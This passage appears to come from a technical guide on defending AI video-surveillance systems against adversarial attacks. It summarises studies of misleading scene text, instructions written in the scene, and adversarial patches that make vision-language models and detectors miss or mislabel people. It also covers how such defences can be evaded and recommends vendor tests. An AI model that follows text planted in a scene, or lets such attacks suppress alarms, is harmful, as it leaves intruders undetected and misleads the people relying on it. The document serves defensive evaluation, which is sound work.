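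The defence helps VLMs much less than it helps search. Dyslexify changes only the summary vector, so it would not help a VLM such as LLaVA, which uses the features of the individual tiles. The concept localisation study therefore silenced the heads for every tile in the encoders of seven VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Average accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 points. The study calls these gains substantial, but the gains on CLIP-style encoders were 17 to 27 points. A vendor that advertises a hardened encoder should therefore also show results for the complete VLM.

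### Replacing words in the picture

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, change the picture instead of the model, so their defence also works with VLMs whose weights are secret. They first tested which changes help, using two VLMs and 600 pictures with misleading text. Before any change, the models answered 57% of the questions correctly. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font or contrast, raised this to 65% on average. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% they reached on the original pictures.

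QuISE uses this result in four steps:

1. The VLM reads the text in the picture, and text-recognition software finds where it is.
2. The VLM selects the text that might influence its answer to the current question.
3. The software makes two copies of the picture and replaces the selected text with different words in each. The new words have nothing to do with the question or the scene.
4. The VLM answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. If not, it keeps the answer to the original picture.

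Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 pictures with misleading text. The recovery rate in the table is the share of attack-induced errors that QuISE corrected. The harm rate is the share of correct answers that it made wrong.

| VLM | Handwritten notes | All attacks | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 89.7% → 98.6% | 46.8% → 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
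| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 92.9% → 98.7% | 43.8% → 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 78.7% → 95.6% | 33.2% → 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% → 99.7% | 72.7% → 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

*Accuracy on attacked pictures without and with QuISE, from Lu and colleagues.*

More than half of the pictures come from one collection, in which a VLM chose the misleading text. These attacks were the strongest. Even with QuISE, InternVL3.5 answered only 39% of the questions about them correctly.

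A simpler defence is to tell the VLM in its system prompt to look for suspicious text or logos before it answers. This is weak on its own. In the same test, it corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors and made 2% to 13% of the correct answers wrong. For LLaVA-OneVision, it lowered accuracy on the handwritten notes from 92.9% to 86.9%.

Lu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. QuISE relies on the VLM under attack to read the text and decide which parts matter, and it falls back on the original answer whenever a step fails. Text that disrupts one of these steps would therefore leave the wrong answer in place. The test covered misleading words and false answers but not written commands, which might interfere with the VLM's part in the defence.

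QuISE also needs short answers that software can compare. It could suit reviewing alerts, where the VLM returns one of a few verdicts. Two free-form descriptions of the same clip will rarely match word for word, so protecting captions would need another way to decide whether two captions agree. When QuISE finds relevant text, the VLM has to process at least six requests instead of one, which is a lot of computation for continuous video.

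### Uniforms, vehicles and other useful text

A defence that makes a model ignore text can cause searches to miss evidence. Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered encoders where the risk from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading it. For a security team, that balance can differ between queries. A search for "man carrying a ladder" doesn't require reading text, but a search for a van with a particular company name does.

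Lu and colleagues measured this cost with 1,000 questions that require reading text in ordinary pictures. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80% of its score. When they replaced the text only once and always accepted the new answer, the model kept 40%. Deleting the text was slightly better than QuISE at stopping attacks, but the three open VLMs kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of their text-reading score.

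The comparison between two copies protects some questions better than others. If an operator asks for the company name on a van, the copies show different names, so the answers differ and QuISE keeps the original answer. If the operator asks whether the van belongs to the police, both copies may produce the answer "no", even for a real police van. An average over many questions can hide this failure, so a site should test its own questions about uniforms and vehicles.

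QuISE turned no correct answer into a wrong one on 9,006 questions that required no reading and asked about objects in ordinary pictures. It therefore introduces errors mainly on questions about text.

An integrator could also store words that appear in the footage in a separate field and run the rest of the search with an encoder whose ability to read text has been weakened. An operator would then see that a result matched "police" because of lettering on a jacket, and could judge the lettering separately. This design is reasonable, but none of these studies tested it.

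### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

Adversarial fine-tuning makes an encoder less sensitive to changes in the pixels. During training, software repeatedly computes a faint change that misleads the encoder, then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the effect. *Robust CLIP* introduced one such method, FARE. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), the altered encoder has to give the attacked picture nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one:

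$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert E_\theta(x+\delta)-E_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert^2$$

δ is the change to picture *x*, ε is the most that any pixel value may change, and θ stands for the encoder's weights. The inner step finds the most harmful change, and the outer step trains the encoder to resist it. Because the embeddings stay close to the originals, the new encoder can replace CLIP's encoder in LLaVA.

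An earlier method, TeCoA, uses ImageNet labels for this training. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), this can fit the encoder too closely to its training task, which FARE avoids by not using labels or the text encoder. The paper proposes a successor that uses text to guide the training again.

In Mei and colleagues' tests, LLaVA's caption score on clean pictures was 11% lower with FARE and 24% lower with TeCoA than with the original encoder. Attacking FARE directly halved the score, while attacking the original encoder removed nearly all of it. Fine-tuning therefore keeps part of its benefit even when the attacker has the new encoder's weights.

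These results concern faint changes to the whole picture, not patches. FARE's stronger version was trained on images whose pixel values were changed by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, but a patch can completely replace the pixels it covers. In Huang and colleagues' test, the two fine-tuned encoders resisted a faint pattern but lost nearly all their accuracy when a patch was used.

Results were more encouraging in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), in which a model controls a simulated robot from camera images and instructions. Adversarial fine-tuning of the model's image encoder lowered the failure rate by 34.2% with the study's own patches, and by 19.1% and 36.0% with patches from two other methods. It also lowered the rate by 21.5% with patches of random noise, so much of the benefit may come from the model handling any unfamiliar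 object in the image better. The study did not involve finding people in footage.

### Secret additions to a public encoder

*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) describes a method that aims to stop attacks computed on a public encoder from working on products that contain it. The vendor adds a few extra vectors, called robustness tokens, which the encoder processes together with the tiles of the picture. The vendor trains these tokens to keep the features of clean pictures unchanged and to restore those of attacked pictures, then keeps the tokens secret.

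Pulfer and colleagues mainly tested DINOv2, an image encoder that does not use text. They trained ten tokens for each of eight versions of the model, using 1,600 pictures. The tokens raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with faint adversarial changes from less than 1% to between 31% and 70%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by only about 0.5 points. Against a different set of attacks, the tokens raised accuracy from less than 2% to between 24% and 60%.

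For CLIP-style models, Pulfer and colleagues compared only the features of clean and attacked pictures. The average cosine similarity ranged from −0.02 to 0.13 without the tokens and from 0.86 to 0.91 with them. This suggests that the method could help video search, but the researchers did not measure search results.

Pulfer and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box because the attacker knows the public encoder, but the attacker does not know the tokens, so these are not adaptive attacks. The tokens are quick to train, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers might train their own and use them to improve the attack. The defence may still be useful against someone who knows only which encoder a vendor chose. If every vendor trained its own tokens, the same attack might work on fewer products, although the researchers did not test this.

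### Finding and removing patches

Patch removal works on the picture before the detector receives it. *DisPatch* uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. It divides the picture into squares like a chessboard and redraws half of them using the other half as context, then the other way round. Patches usually change more than ordinary objects when the generator redraws them, because it learned from ordinary photographs. The software sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed and replaces the group that changed more:

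$$\hat I=A\odot\tilde I+(1-A)\odot I$$

*I* is the original picture, *Ĩ* the redrawn one, and *A* a map with 1 for each pixel to replace and 0 for the others.

The researchers compared several defences on 288 photographs with a digital patch on every person. The table gives average precision for three closed-set detectors, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Pictures with patches |
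|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 68.6 |
| SAC | 92.4 | 70.1 |
| NutNet | 94.3 | 81.2 |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 83.4 |
| PAD | 93.9 | 87.2 |
| DisPatch | 95.1 | 89.3 |

*Average over the detectors and three kinds of patch, from *DisPatch*.*

DisPatch improved average precision on ordinary pictures, perhaps because the generator and the detectors were trained on the same collection, COCO. Footage from a dark yard may differ more from COCO. Average recall, the share of people found across several standards of box accuracy, fell slightly, from 71.8 to 70.5. DisPatch always divides the pixels into two groups, so it redraws parts of a picture even when the picture contains no patch.

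With printed patches, YOLOv3 failed in 80% to 100% of frames without DisPatch, depending on the lighting, and in 17% to 26% with it. Faster R-CNN failed in 36% to 43% of frames without DisPatch and in 0% to 9% with it. The test used a strict confidence threshold, so some of the improvement may be higher confidence for people the detector had already found. DisPatch was less effective against printed patches meant to cause a false detection of any kind, reducing their success rate from 42% to 25%.

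*DisPatch* also includes an adaptive attack, with patches computed for YOLOv3 to both hide people and survive the redrawing. The two goals conflicted. Without a defence, the ordinary patch lowered average precision to 49.8, but the adaptive versions lowered it only to between 76.1 and 85.7. With DisPatch, precision stayed above 90 for all of them. A second kind of patch gave similar results. This is good evidence that the defence withstands this kind of attack, but another adaptive attack might do better.

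The defence takes 0.32 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card. If the detector used eight frames from every ten seconds of video, one card could process three cameras' video in real time. If it used every frame at 25 frames per second, ten seconds of video from one camera would take 80 seconds to process. *DisPatch* therefore recommends the method mainly for recorded footage. An investigator could apply it to a suspicious clip, but it would not help when the detector misses a person and nobody has reason to check the clip. The investigator should also keep the original, because the cleaned picture contains content that a generator made up.

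Other defences only flag pictures that look manipulated. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests such a detector with three CLIP-style encoders and five attack methods. The tests include training the detector on one method and trying it on the other four, as well as an adaptive test. But the collections contain small pictures, and the attacks alter the image file. A warning would be useful to a security team even if it did not recover the missing person, as long as false warnings were rare.

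### Guarantees against a single patch

A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attack within stated limits. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence included in *DisPatch*'s comparison, covers different parts of the picture in turn and combines the detector's results. If a cover hides the whole patch, the patch cannot affect the detector's result for that version of the picture. The guarantee holds only if the picture contains one patch.

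The *DisPatch* test broke this condition by giving every person a patch. Compared with no defence, ObjectSeeker lowered average precision for Faster R-CNN and DETR from 70.4 to 49.7 on pictures with patches, and from 95.4 to 90.1 on ordinary pictures.

The attack was outside the guarantee's limits, so the result does not disprove the guarantee. But such attacks could happen in practice, since two people can walk through a gate together and one person can wear patches on a shirt and a bag. A buyer of a "certified" product should ask how many patches the guarantee covers, how large they may be, and what share of real detections at the site it protects.

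### Which models the tests covered

None of these experiments tested a defence on an open-vocabulary detector.

| Defence | Models in the tests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off text-reading heads | CLIP-style models and seven VLMs | No |
| QuISE | Four VLMs | No |
| Adversarially fine-tuned encoders | CLIP-style models, VLMs and a robot-control model | Yes, with faint changes |
| Robustness Tokens | DINOv2 and other image encoders, including CLIP-style ones | No |
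| DisPatch | Five closed-set detectors | Yes, on YOLOv3 |
| ObjectSeeker | Two closed-set detectors | Guarantee for one patch only |

DisPatch redraws the image before it reaches a detector, so an integrator could place it in front of YOLO-World or Grounding DINO. It is unclear whether this would help, because redrawing might also remove details needed to match a query such as "man carrying a ladder".

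### Combining models and sensors

A system can use a second model in two ways. It can raise an alarm if either model reports a person, or only if both do. If the models miss people with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and fail independently, the system misses

$$p_1p_2\quad\text{(either is enough)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_1+p_2-p_1p_2\quad\text{(both must agree)}$$

If two models have miss rates of 20% and 10% and fail independently, a system that raises an alarm when either model detects an event misses 2% of events, while one that requires both to detect it misses 28%. Correlated failures raise the 2% figure, to at most 10%. The either-model system also produces more false alarms, because it keeps those of both models.

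The second arrangement requires a VLM to confirm every alarm. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets someone who wants to go unnoticed suppress an alarm by fooling the VLM alone. Experiments support some of the choices that follow, but none used a complete surveillance system.

A closed-set detector run beside the VLM cannot follow written instructions, so it still detects a person when a sign makes the VLM deny that anyone is present. It does not generally protect against patches. In Liang and colleagues' test, patches made for the three closed-set detectors succeeded more often than those made for any of the five VLMs.

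**Models of different origin.** Models with different encoders are less likely to fail together, but Mei and colleagues' results varied so much with the surrogate and target models that a buyer has to measure how much the risk falls.

A thermal camera can give attackers another obstacle, since patterns made for ordinary cameras may not affect it. But thermal cameras are also vulnerable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list five physical attacks on infrared person detectors, some of which use clothing.

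### Measures that rest on reasoning

Door contacts, light barriers and badge readers do not depend on what a person's clothes look like. If a door opens and the video software detects nobody, staff have a reason to watch the clip. This makes up for the main weakness of camera-only systems, which is that a miss leaves no trace. These sensors have their own faults and cover only certain places.

Requiring agreement over several frames helps against one kind of error and can worsen another. Suppose a misleading word is readable in two of eight frames. Software that stores a label after a single match will store the wrong one, but software that requires a majority will not. Now take the earlier example of a patch that hides a person in 55% of frames, independently each time. The probability of detecting him in at least *k* of *n* frames is

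$$P(\text{at least }k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}0.45^{\,i}\,0.55^{\,n-i}$$

With eight frames, the system almost always detects the person at least once, but detects him in a majority of frames in only 26% of cases. Where intruders are the main concern, the system should therefore require few detections to raise an alarm, and use majority votes for labels and descriptions. Neighbouring frames look alike, so more frames will help less in practice than in this example.

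Human confirmation works only if the reviewer sees the footage, because someone who reads just the VLM's caption can't check it against the video. Reviewers also need time, and a system that sends them hundreds of false alarms a day may lead them to dismiss real ones.

A VLM should not be able to delete an alarm or stop it from reaching a person. It can lower an alarm's priority, and staff can check a random sample of the alarms it rejects. If the VLM wrongly rejects five real alarms and staff check 10% of all rejected ones, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. Alarms from doors, fences and other critical points could bypass the VLM.

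Software that summarizes captions should treat any text copied from the scene as evidence, not as an instruction. The VLM should not have permission to unlock a door, change an alarm rule or erase a recording. These limits reduce the harm that an instruction written in the scene can cause, but they do not make the VLM's answers more accurate.

### What to ask a vendor

A buyer cannot interpret a test without knowing what the product contains. The vendor should disclose:

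- the detector, image encoder and VLM in use, with their versions, and which of the product's functions share an encoder;
- whether anyone fine-tuned these models, who did so and with what data, since an outside party could have added a backdoor;
- the confidence thresholds, the number of frames processed, and any fixed questions or queries;
- which defences are active, how they treat text in the scene, and whether operators can switch them off for a search;
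- whether the VLM can reject or delay an alarm, and how long the system keeps rejected alarms.

The vendor may prefer to share some of this under a confidentiality agreement. An independent laboratory can also receive the details and publish only the results.

The test should use the complete product, and the buyer should ask for:

- separate results for missed people, false matches and false descriptions, with each defence on and off;
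- a plain object of the same size as a control;
- an adaptive attack by testers who know the defence, and cases with several people carrying patches;
- ordinary footage from the site, including night scenes and queries about real uniforms and vehicle lettering;
- the processing delay with all cameras running;
- the result for every clip, so that the buyer can compare failures with those of a second product.

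A demonstration with a ready-made adversarial shirt is weak evidence that a product has a defence, because an old pattern can fail even against an undefended detector that a new patch would still fool.

The number of trials matters too. If a product makes no error in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 14% after 20 trials, 5% after 60 and 1% after 300. The contract should also require the vendor to announce model updates and repeat the tests, because a new encoder or VLM can change all of these results.
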